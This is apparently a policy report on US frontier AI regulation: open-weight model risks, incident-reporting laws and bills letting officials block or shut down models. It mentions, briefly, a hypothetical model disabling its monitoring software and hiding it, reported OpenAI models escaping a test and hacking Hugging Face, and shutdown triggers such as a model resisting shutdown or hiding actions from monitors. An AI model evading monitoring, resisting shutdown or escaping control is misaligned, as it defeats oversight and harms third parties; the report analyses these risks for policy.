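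Open-weight models already pose a practical danger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment with GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor. Researchers gave the model Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do the same without an account at any AI company.

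### What people gain

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers to summarise patient records, so the records never leave the building. Researchers with access to the weights can study how a model works inside, which they can't do through a chat window. AISI's transparency team relies on published weights for some of its safety research.

Open models are also cheaper to run, for attackers as well as legitimate users. AISI calculates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

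Downloadable weights also make users less dependent on the supplier. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in June, its customers could do nothing about it, whereas a company running a downloaded model would have kept working. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives examples of people whom the large suppliers might never have served. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones with no signal.

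Nvidia and 24 other companies made the broader case for open weights in July, in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Many of the signatories profit from open models, Nvidia by selling the chips that run them. But they have a point about defenders whom closed developers turn away or never vet. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the hosting site, used GLM-5.2 for defence. The argument is weaker for the most capable models, because developers can give many verified defenders access to those without giving it to every attacker.

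### How far open models trail

On 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each gap by looking back to the first day a public closed model had scored as high as the open model on an index of overall ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

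The gap between open and closed models seems to be wider in cyber capabilities. On 16 October Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months, based on when closed models first matched GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of cyber ability. AISI had earlier estimated four to seven months, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured six to ten months, so the gap may have narrowed.

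Estimates of how far open models lag behind depend on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public benchmark, even unintentionally, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
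| Raschka | Overall ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | Overall ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

These figures show the limit on how much time officials can gain by restricting a closed model. The most useful figure is the lag on the day an open model's weights come out, which is how long people had to wait for an equivalent they could download. For Kimi K3.1 Pro it was 64 days. If officials had kept Fable 5.1 from the public, and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, anyone could have downloaded a model with the same overall score about two months later. A 30-day hold would have covered nearly half of that time. A six-month hold would have kept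 Fable 5.1 from Americans for about four months after they could get its general abilities elsewhere, without Anthropic's safeguards.

In cyber, a restriction might stay useful for about half a year, long enough for defenders to patch a good deal of software. That is an average, and a particular dangerous ability may spread faster or more slowly. AISI warns that its results don't predict how quickly open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that restricting closed models was already pointless. That was premature, since GLM-5.2 scored well under half of Mythos Preview's points on ExploitBench, but restricting any given model could become pointless within months.

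### US policy since 2024

President Biden's 2023 order asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

The export rule of January 2025 went further, but it exempted any weights that a developer had published. It controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, except any that were weaker than the best open model, since a foreign buyer could download the better model instead. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

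Since then the administration has mostly encouraged open models. Its 2025 AI Action Plan supports their use, according to a summary in the AGORA policy database, *2025 AI Action Plan*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a June memorandum that directs national security agencies to adapt the best open-source technology. But the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies, Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

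The August framework's exemption for open-weight models may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to these models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that an exempt model might be reviewed if its abilities increased sharply.

The exemption for open models is hard to justify. If open models are too weak to worry about, they will fall below the ability threshold and would not be reviewed anyway. The exemption affects only open models strong enough to pass the threshold, which are the ones officials most need to review before anyone can download them.

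The Super Intelligence Force has not filled this gap. According to Daws, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations proposed open-weight security as one of its priorities, but none of the deadlines that the task force agreed with developers in December specifically covers published weights. Like the other signatories, Meta and Nvidia, which both publish models, have to hire auditors, but an audit that finds a fault after publication comes too late to fix copies already downloaded.

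Congress has shown more interest in acting before release. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills in December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The FRONTIER Act defines the models it covers by training compute and generality, so a model with published weights could still be covered. To block an open-weight model, the government would have to act before its weights were published.

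### What to require before publication

**Stricter testing.** Testers should treat an open-weight model as an attacker would, by removing its refusals, training it further on dangerous tasks and giving it tools. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss, even when trained to be as capable as OpenAI could make it in biology and cybersecurity, did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and added little to what other open models could do. Such a test costs more than an ordinary review and can't anticipate every later technique, but it gives officials a realistic measure of how much risk a release would add.

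**Delayed publication.** A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Companies already do this for their own reasons. For example, customers were using Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July while AISI was still waiting for the weights. A few weeks of closed service let the developer see how people misuse the model and give defenders time to patch vulnerabilities. As with closed models, the delay helps less in biology.

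**Removing dangerous training data.** A model can't easily reveal what it never learned, so a developer can filter out texts about, say, making pathogens more dangerous. This safeguard stays in the weights, which is a great advantage when anyone can download them. The best public evidence is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on filtered data. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the others and did as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the missing knowledge, even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

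That is far better than refusals do, but it is less of a barrier than it sounds. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the formula given earlier, which is less than a day's work for one modern AI chip. Collecting that much relevant text is probably harder than paying for the computing. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so an attacker with a search tool may not need to retrain the model. These were also small models, and a frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

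Filtering training data looks less promising for cyber, because finding flaws and writing good software require much of the same knowledge. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai described the cyber abilities of its GLM-5.3 model as "emergent" and said that every gain over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model. Removing hacking manuals from the original data would probably not have prevented the cyber gains. Outsiders would also struggle to check a filter, since none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included a full account of the training data.

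**No restriction** is the right choice for most open-weight models today. Ergo came out about three months behind the leading Chinese model, so withholding it would have kept little from attackers, at least in general ability.

A sensible rule would combine these options. Every developer planning to publish a frontier model would run the stricter test. If the model added little to those already available, the developer could publish it immediately. If it was clearly ahead in cyber capabilities, the developer would delay publication while defenders used it. If it was clearly ahead in dangerous biology, the developer would withhold the weights until it had removed that ability or similar models were available elsewhere. A compulsory rule would also have to survive First Amendment objections to restraining publication.

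### Whether US rules only help Chinese developers

Critics of such rules say they would bind American companies while Chinese companies kept publishing. The recent record supports this concern, as all four 2026 entries in the timeline of key open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) are Chinese. If American developers stopped publishing, hospitals and universities would still want open models and would get them from China. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, warns against ceding this market.

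But Chinese developers depend partly on American ones. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. If Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models, holding back a closed model also delays its imitators, so the restriction gains more time than the measured lag suggests. Sources disagree about how much more. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes a US official who said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

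Governments can't simply ban the technique, because developers everywhere use it legitimately to improve their own models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the US government had not put Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign firms. Anthropic has responded with technical measures, such as stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

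Limits on chips could lengthen the lag too. A US rule of 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to that computing power. Officials shouldn't yet plan on a longer lag, because this is one company's forecast and the rule is less than a month old.

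The Chinese government is unlikely to stop the release of open models. It proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The US government could discourage American firms from using Chinese models, and *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes officials considering procurement limits and security warnings. Those measures might protect the firms' data, but they would not stop criminals from using the models.

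The objection to holding back an American model is therefore strong when the model is no better than what Chinese companies already publish. It is much weaker when the model is well ahead, because publishing the weights would also give them to Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could build on them immediately without having to distil the model.

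## Duties after release and the role of the states

Some faults in a new model will appear only after release, because government testers may have 30 days with it, while the public may send it millions of requests in the first week. The developer of a closed model then has to notice misuse, correct it, report serious incidents to the authorities and, in an emergency, take the model offline. State laws already require some of this, and bills in Congress address the rest. Several of those bills would also override state laws.

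### Monitoring and correction

Misuse may become visible only across many requests. Someone who asks how to get around the login limit on one website may own the site, but someone who asks the same about 400 websites almost certainly doesn't own them all. The developer can then ban that person's account or, if many people use the same trick, retrain the filter, block one ability for everyone, or go back to an earlier version of the model.

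Developers have to keep records of what people ask in order to detect patterns of misuse. A hospital or law firm may want the developer to delete records of its requests quickly to protect patients or clients, but quick deletion can also hide an attacker who works slowly. A reasonable compromise is to keep records longer only for people who use the model's riskiest abilities.

Outsiders can't see these records, so they depend on the developer to look for problems and report them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will question companies about how they monitor models after deployment.

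### Three state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Employees may be the only people able to reveal an incident that managers would prefer to hide. The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

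From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, which is less than a day's revenue for any company above the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold.

Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unlike incident reports, audits can reveal weak monitoring before anything goes wrong.

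California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the law defines these narrowly for misuse. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from misuse counts only if it is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a criminal tricked a model into helping shut down one hospital, the developer would probably not have to report it. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

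Suppose a large developer confirms an incident of this last kind at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027. While working for a customer, its model switched off the software that monitors it and hid the fact. If the incident qualifies in both states, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Deadline | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 am | Police or another suitable authority, under California's law | The incident, but only if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
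| Thursday 4 March, 9 am | The AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services | That a critical safety incident has happened, with a short description |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use |
| About January 2028 | The public, from California's annual summary | Anonymous information, combined with other incidents |

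The developer would have to report the incident to New York 12 days before it had to report to California. It would probably send both states the same report on Thursday to meet New York's deadline. Federal officials would have no right to a report under either law, although California can pass one on. Neither reporting rule requires the developer to tell its customers, so a hospital could keep using the model for months without hearing of the incident.

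A developer that has to report within three days may not yet know what caused the failure. The best solution is to require a brief first notice, then a fuller report once the developer has investigated.

### The federal reporting bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) takes this approach. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 25 June. A developer would have to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity within seven days, or sooner if serious harm was imminent, and add details later. In the example above, Commerce would hear by 8 March. It would then have 48 hours to pass the most urgent reports to ten congressional leaders and committee chairs.

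The bill covers dangerous abilities as well as incidents. A developer would have to report any covered model that could seriously help people attack critical infrastructure, or help them make a biological weapon they couldn't otherwise make. The seven-day period starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes this, which may be before release. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous model in time to ask for a delay, even if its developer had declined the voluntary review.

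Developers would also have to report near misses, in which only luck prevented harm. If a model gave someone a workable plan for a weapon but the person lacked the skill to follow it, Moran's bill would require a report and California's law would not. These reports are probably the most useful kind, because they show where safeguards failed before anyone was hurt.

In exchange, no government could use a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting rules themselves. Aviation regulators offer similar protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, which encourages candour. But the bill also lets agencies use reports to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. If a report led to a shutdown order, the developer would surely argue that the order was prohibited regulation, and the government would argue that it was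 permitted prevention. Congress should specify in the bill whether agencies can use reports to justify such orders.

The FRONTIER Act would set a faster federal reporting deadline of 72 hours, down from 15 days in the bill's June draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The theft of model weights would have to be reported even if nobody had yet been harmed, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary. This is a clear improvement on California's rule, because officials can still warn likely victims in the days after a theft.

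### Ordering a shutdown

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical means to shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Moran and Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI models had just broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

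Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something that its developer or operator hadn't intended, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from monitoring.
- It escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator hadn't intended.

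This list covers misbehaviour by a model better than misuse by people. If intelligence agencies learned that a gang was about to attack hospitals with a jailbroken model, the Secretary would apparently have to wait until the attack had caused enough deaths or financial losses. Yet the last item sets no minimum harm, so it could cover a coding agent that changed a minor setting without permission. The bill also excludes behaviour during structured testing. Since the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't apply, although a test that reaches another company's computers hardly counts as the bill's "controlled environment".

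The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could suspend a single account, end everyone's access or shut the model down completely. The developer would have to preserve the weights and records, and warn users as far as practicable. Disobeying the order could cost $20 million a day. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. A federal appeals court could also review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it.

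These omissions matter because shutting down a model could harm many people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital may use one to draft notes, sort patients' messages or flag urgent scans. If the model suddenly stopped working, staff would have to do this work by hand, and some patients would wait longer. The hospital might not even know which of its systems would fail, because it may have bought them from companies that use the model through an API. Other firms would have their customer service interrupted or their software left unfinished. Security teams would lose a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could keep using open-weight models.

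The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses this. It would require Homeland Security to consider backup systems, earlier versions of a model and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing general rules on shutdowns, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat that requirement. Developers should keep an earlier version ready for hospitals and other essential services, and those customers should practise switching to it, because software built around one model may behave differently with another.

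The evidence required should depend on how much harm the order would do. Suspicious records are enough to suspend one account for a day. For a complete shutdown, officials should have records or test results that an outside expert can check. They should also explain why a narrower step wouldn't work and what the model adds beyond those that would remain online. The Fable 5 dispute centred on that last comparison. In the March example, one incident with one customer would justify stopping the model from running commands on other people's computers, but not from answering questions. A full shutdown would make sense if copies were evading monitoring elsewhere and the developer couldn't find them.

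When officials must act before they have good evidence, their order should expire quickly unless they produce that evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let a provisional order last 45 days and a final one 90. It would also make the Commerce Secretary justify the order at a hearing and require each order to state the conditions for lifting it. This is much better than an order with no end date, but 45 days is a long time for a hospital to go without a tool because of a preliminary finding. Two weeks would usually be enough for outside testers to repeat the government's main test.

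As with a delay before release, officials should state in the order which test result would end it, and the order should lapse if they can't. Hospitals could get access first, with close monitoring.

### Liability

Reports and shutdowns don't compensate people harmed by a model, but those people can sue under general state law, including the law on defective products. A victim of misuse would find it hard to win, because the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm and could have got the same help from another model. A jury would therefore have to assess the model's marginal risk, as officials do before release, but in a case with a known victim.

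The developer's records would often be the best evidence, so a duty to preserve them is valuable. Moran's bill would keep an incident report out of court but let victims prove the same facts from other sources. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, senators were also discussing a duty of care in September that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty could give courts a clearer standard. Still, lawsuits take years, and after a catastrophe the developer might not be able to pay.

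### Whether federal law should override the states

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The order didn't cancel any of them, because a president generally can't do so alone (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws. It also told agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws.

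Bullock doubted that the lawsuits would defeat laws like New York's. The task force was expected to argue that such laws burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives this objection unless it discriminates against out-of-state businesses. The threat to funding seemed stronger, since it covered part of a broadband programme, worth an estimated $21 billion or more nationwide. But wealthy states can afford to lose their share, including California and New York, which both have frontier laws.

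Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's sponsors described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new federal standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three. States would have kept their rules on how people use AI, along with product liability claims, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

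The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws only on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that this preemption would never expire. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would override state laws too. The SAFE AI Act would instead let states go further. In November Rep. Sara Jacobs called its outline "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it left room for Utah and other states to add their own safeguards.

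Supporters of one national rule point out that a model is the same in every state. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" in a framework quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks also cross state lines. A developer dealing with a serious attack shouldn't have to fill in a different form for every state, and federal officials have classified intelligence that could show whether an incident is part of a larger pattern. Some also object to state rules on democratic grounds. Developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so California's legislature can in effect set rules for people in Ohio, who can't vote it out.

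Supporters of state rules answer that the state laws exist and a federal one doesn't. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling while the technology was moving fast. States can also try different methods, as Illinois is doing with audits, and their attorneys general can act when a federal administration is too friendly to developers or too busy. The differences between state laws aren't very burdensome yet, since a developer that meets New York's reporting deadline will usually meet California's too.

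The case for preemption therefore depends on what Congress offers in return. LawAI, a legal research group, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. On incident reporting, the FRONTIER Act offers a fair exchange, since it would require reports as quickly as New York does and is stricter than California on stolen weights. It would also require annual audits of large developers, as Illinois will. The greater loss from preemption would be the states' power to respond to dangers that Congress hasn't foreseen.

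A good compromise would preempt state duties only on subjects where an equally strong federal duty is already in effect. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write several of its main rules, and the state laws should stay in force until those rules take effect. Developers could file one federal report, which states would receive automatically. The preemption should expire after a few years so that Congress has to reconsider it.

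A federal floor needs careful drafting too, because it isn't always clear which of two rules is stronger. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than the seven days in Moran's bill, but Moran's bill covers near misses. If Congress passed that bill as a floor, the simplest solution would be to make developers follow both rules.

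## Bills that would let the government block a release

Under a federal reporting law, officials would learn that a model was dangerous, but they would still need a way to block its release. At present they have to interpret export controls broadly or persuade the developer to wait. Three proposals in Congress would give the government explicit power to block a release: the SAFE AI Act in the House, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Senate leaders have also discussed a bill of their own.

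According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models. The bills differ mainly in what a developer could do without permission. MONITOR would require the developer to wait for approval, SAFE would require the model to meet government safety standards, and FRONTIER would let the developer proceed unless officials intervened.

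### The SAFE AI Act

Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft is meant to gather comments before the bill is introduced.

The Commerce Department would regulate developers, partly through CAISI, and government evaluators would work inside the companies. The evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff used it, and again before the developer released it to outsiders. The June executive order's review doesn't require testing before internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A block for failing the standards would presumably last until a fixed version passed.

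The Secretary could also halt a model in an emergency. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes this as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors promise due process, but their November announcement doesn't give a time limit for a halt or name a court to hear appeals. Congress should specify both in the bill, since Anthropic had neither protection in June.

Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. They would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The liability rule would help victims like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models hacked during a test in July. It is less clear that the rule would help someone harmed by a criminal who used a model as a tool.

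The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI limit the speed of progress by requiring a company to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. For example, a company might promise that no model would score more than 200 points above its predecessor on CAISI's scale, so each model's odds of solving a task would be at most about three times its predecessor's.

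CAISI would probably need limits on both capability scores and training compute, because capability scores are available only after training and compute totals don't reflect gains in efficiency. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

The government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the act's other duties would start only after 18 months. If cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, the pace AISI estimated in February, they would grow about 14-fold before those duties began. A new agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but incident reporting and access for existing CAISI staff could start much sooner.

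### The MONITOR Act

Schiff's bill would create a licensing system overseen by a regulator in the Commerce Department. Independent verification organizations would do the testing, and no advanced model could be released without approval. The regulator could therefore block a model by not approving it, and could do so indefinitely unless the law set a deadline.

The earlier Hawley–Blumenthal bill used a similar mechanism. It would keep a system out of interstate commerce until the system met safety criteria, and the Energy Department would run the tests (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). MONITOR would instead give oversight to the Commerce Department and testing to private bodies.

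Federal courts can normally review an agency's refusal to grant a licence, unless Congress limits that review. But winning a lawsuit after a year would be of little use to a developer whose model became outdated in six months. A fast appeal would matter more here than under FRONTIER, where a developer needs no approval.

Hashim and colleagues' comparison lists no penalties or start date for MONITOR. The size of the penalties matters because a company might treat a small fine as a business expense. The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day is less than the daily revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

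Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That fits how OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 until officials cleared it. A statute could improve on that arrangement by giving developers published criteria and a decision they could challenge.

### FRONTIER and the Great American AI Act

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities led her to support it. According to DLA Piper, the draft has four parts, which cover frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed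 the draft within hours of its release.

In July the two sponsors introduced only the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed its override of state laws, shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and included an emergency power. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart", meaning it mostly helps officials see what developers are doing, but adds that it now has "a big stick attached".

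After these changes, Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the draft, supported the new bill, according to a Trahan statement published by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) suggests.

Trahan has revised the bill again. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version, like SAFE and MONITOR, would leave stronger state laws in place. They also report that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. The two changes are probably connected, because Obernolte had wanted from the start to override state laws.

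The regulator in the July text is an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they were following their published safety frameworks. For very large developers, a licensed verification organization would also assess whether the developers' frameworks and safeguards were adequate. Fathom, which supports this approach, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for a new law.

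The House of Representatives text defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of harm above California's threshold (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) from one incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping control.

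This test sensibly counts a model's benefits, but it doesn't require developers to add every worthwhile safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes because it would save 10,000 lives through better medicines and cause 1,000 expected deaths through misuse. Now suppose a better filter would prevent 900 of those deaths but slow research enough that 100 fewer people are saved. The filter is clearly worth having, but the developer wouldn't need it to pass. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that prevents more harm than it causes.

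The definition handles comparisons with existing tools better. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, unless the source is another general-purpose model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a rival's chatbot gives them too. However, another clause covers only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from an open-weight model is publicly available. The bill should state that both clauses use the same baseline.

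Fathom praises the July bill for setting one public standard, while Hashim and colleagues say the revised version has no binding federal safety standards. These descriptions may be compatible, because verifiers can judge safeguards against a general goal even if the government doesn't prescribe a test that each model has to pass.

Under the July version, Commerce could block a model using the bill's 45-day provisional orders and 90-day final orders. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This would discourage lenient reports but could also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves.

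Under that text, large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. That deadline would fall about six months after the one for Commerce's main rules. The timetable is faster than SAFE's, partly because the government would have less to set up.

### The Senate talks

In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. According to a Reuters account relayed by Stan, it would let the government block certain models that it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws and create a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks.

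The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz, who had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, said he was working on biological and nuclear risks. Around the same time, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. Hashim and colleagues' December list of serious bills includes nothing from these talks.

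| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commerce, partly through CAISI | New Commerce regulator | Under Secretary of Commerce | Undecided in September |
| Tester | Government staff inside companies | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Disputed |
| Standard | Set by the government | Regulator's approval | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk (July text) | Duty of care |
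| Who can block | Commerce Secretary | Regulator | Commerce Secretary | Government, with details undecided |
| Length of block | Presumably until the model passes | Until approval | 45 days, or 90 for a final order (July text) | Undecided |
| Appeal | Due process promised | Ordinary court review, unless limited | Government must justify its order at a hearing (July text) | Federal court |

### One vaccine model under three bills

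Suppose each bill became law on 1 March 2027. On 1 October 2028, testers report on a new closed model from a very large developer. The model designs vaccines much better than any earlier model, but if someone bypasses its filters, it can also help a trained biologist overcome a problem that usually stops people from producing a dangerous virus. The developer needs a month to repair the filters, and testers need two weeks to check the repair.

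Under **SAFE**, the main duties took effect a month ago, on 1 September. Evaluators have tested the model before the developer's own scientists could use it, so nobody has designed a vaccine with it yet. The model's skill with vaccines counts in its favor only if the government's biology standard considers benefits. If the model fails that standard, the Secretary blocks it, the developer repairs the filters, and the evaluators test it again. Release could then come in mid-November. If the block also covers limited access, vaccine researchers outside the company have to wait until then too.

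Under **MONITOR**, the developer's scientists can apparently start work immediately, because it is release that requires approval. The verifier reports the finding, and the regulator withholds approval while the developer fixes the problem. If the regulator then takes 60 days to decide, the model comes out in mid-January 2029. Vaccine researchers could get it much sooner if the law allowed approval for selected users.

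Under **FRONTIER**, the developer follows its own framework to decide whether to release the model, and doesn't need permission. It could release the model on 1 October, against the verifier's advice, unless Commerce issued a provisional order. Under the July text, that order could last until 15 November, about when the repair would be ready. If the repair failed, a final order could block the release until 13 February 2029.

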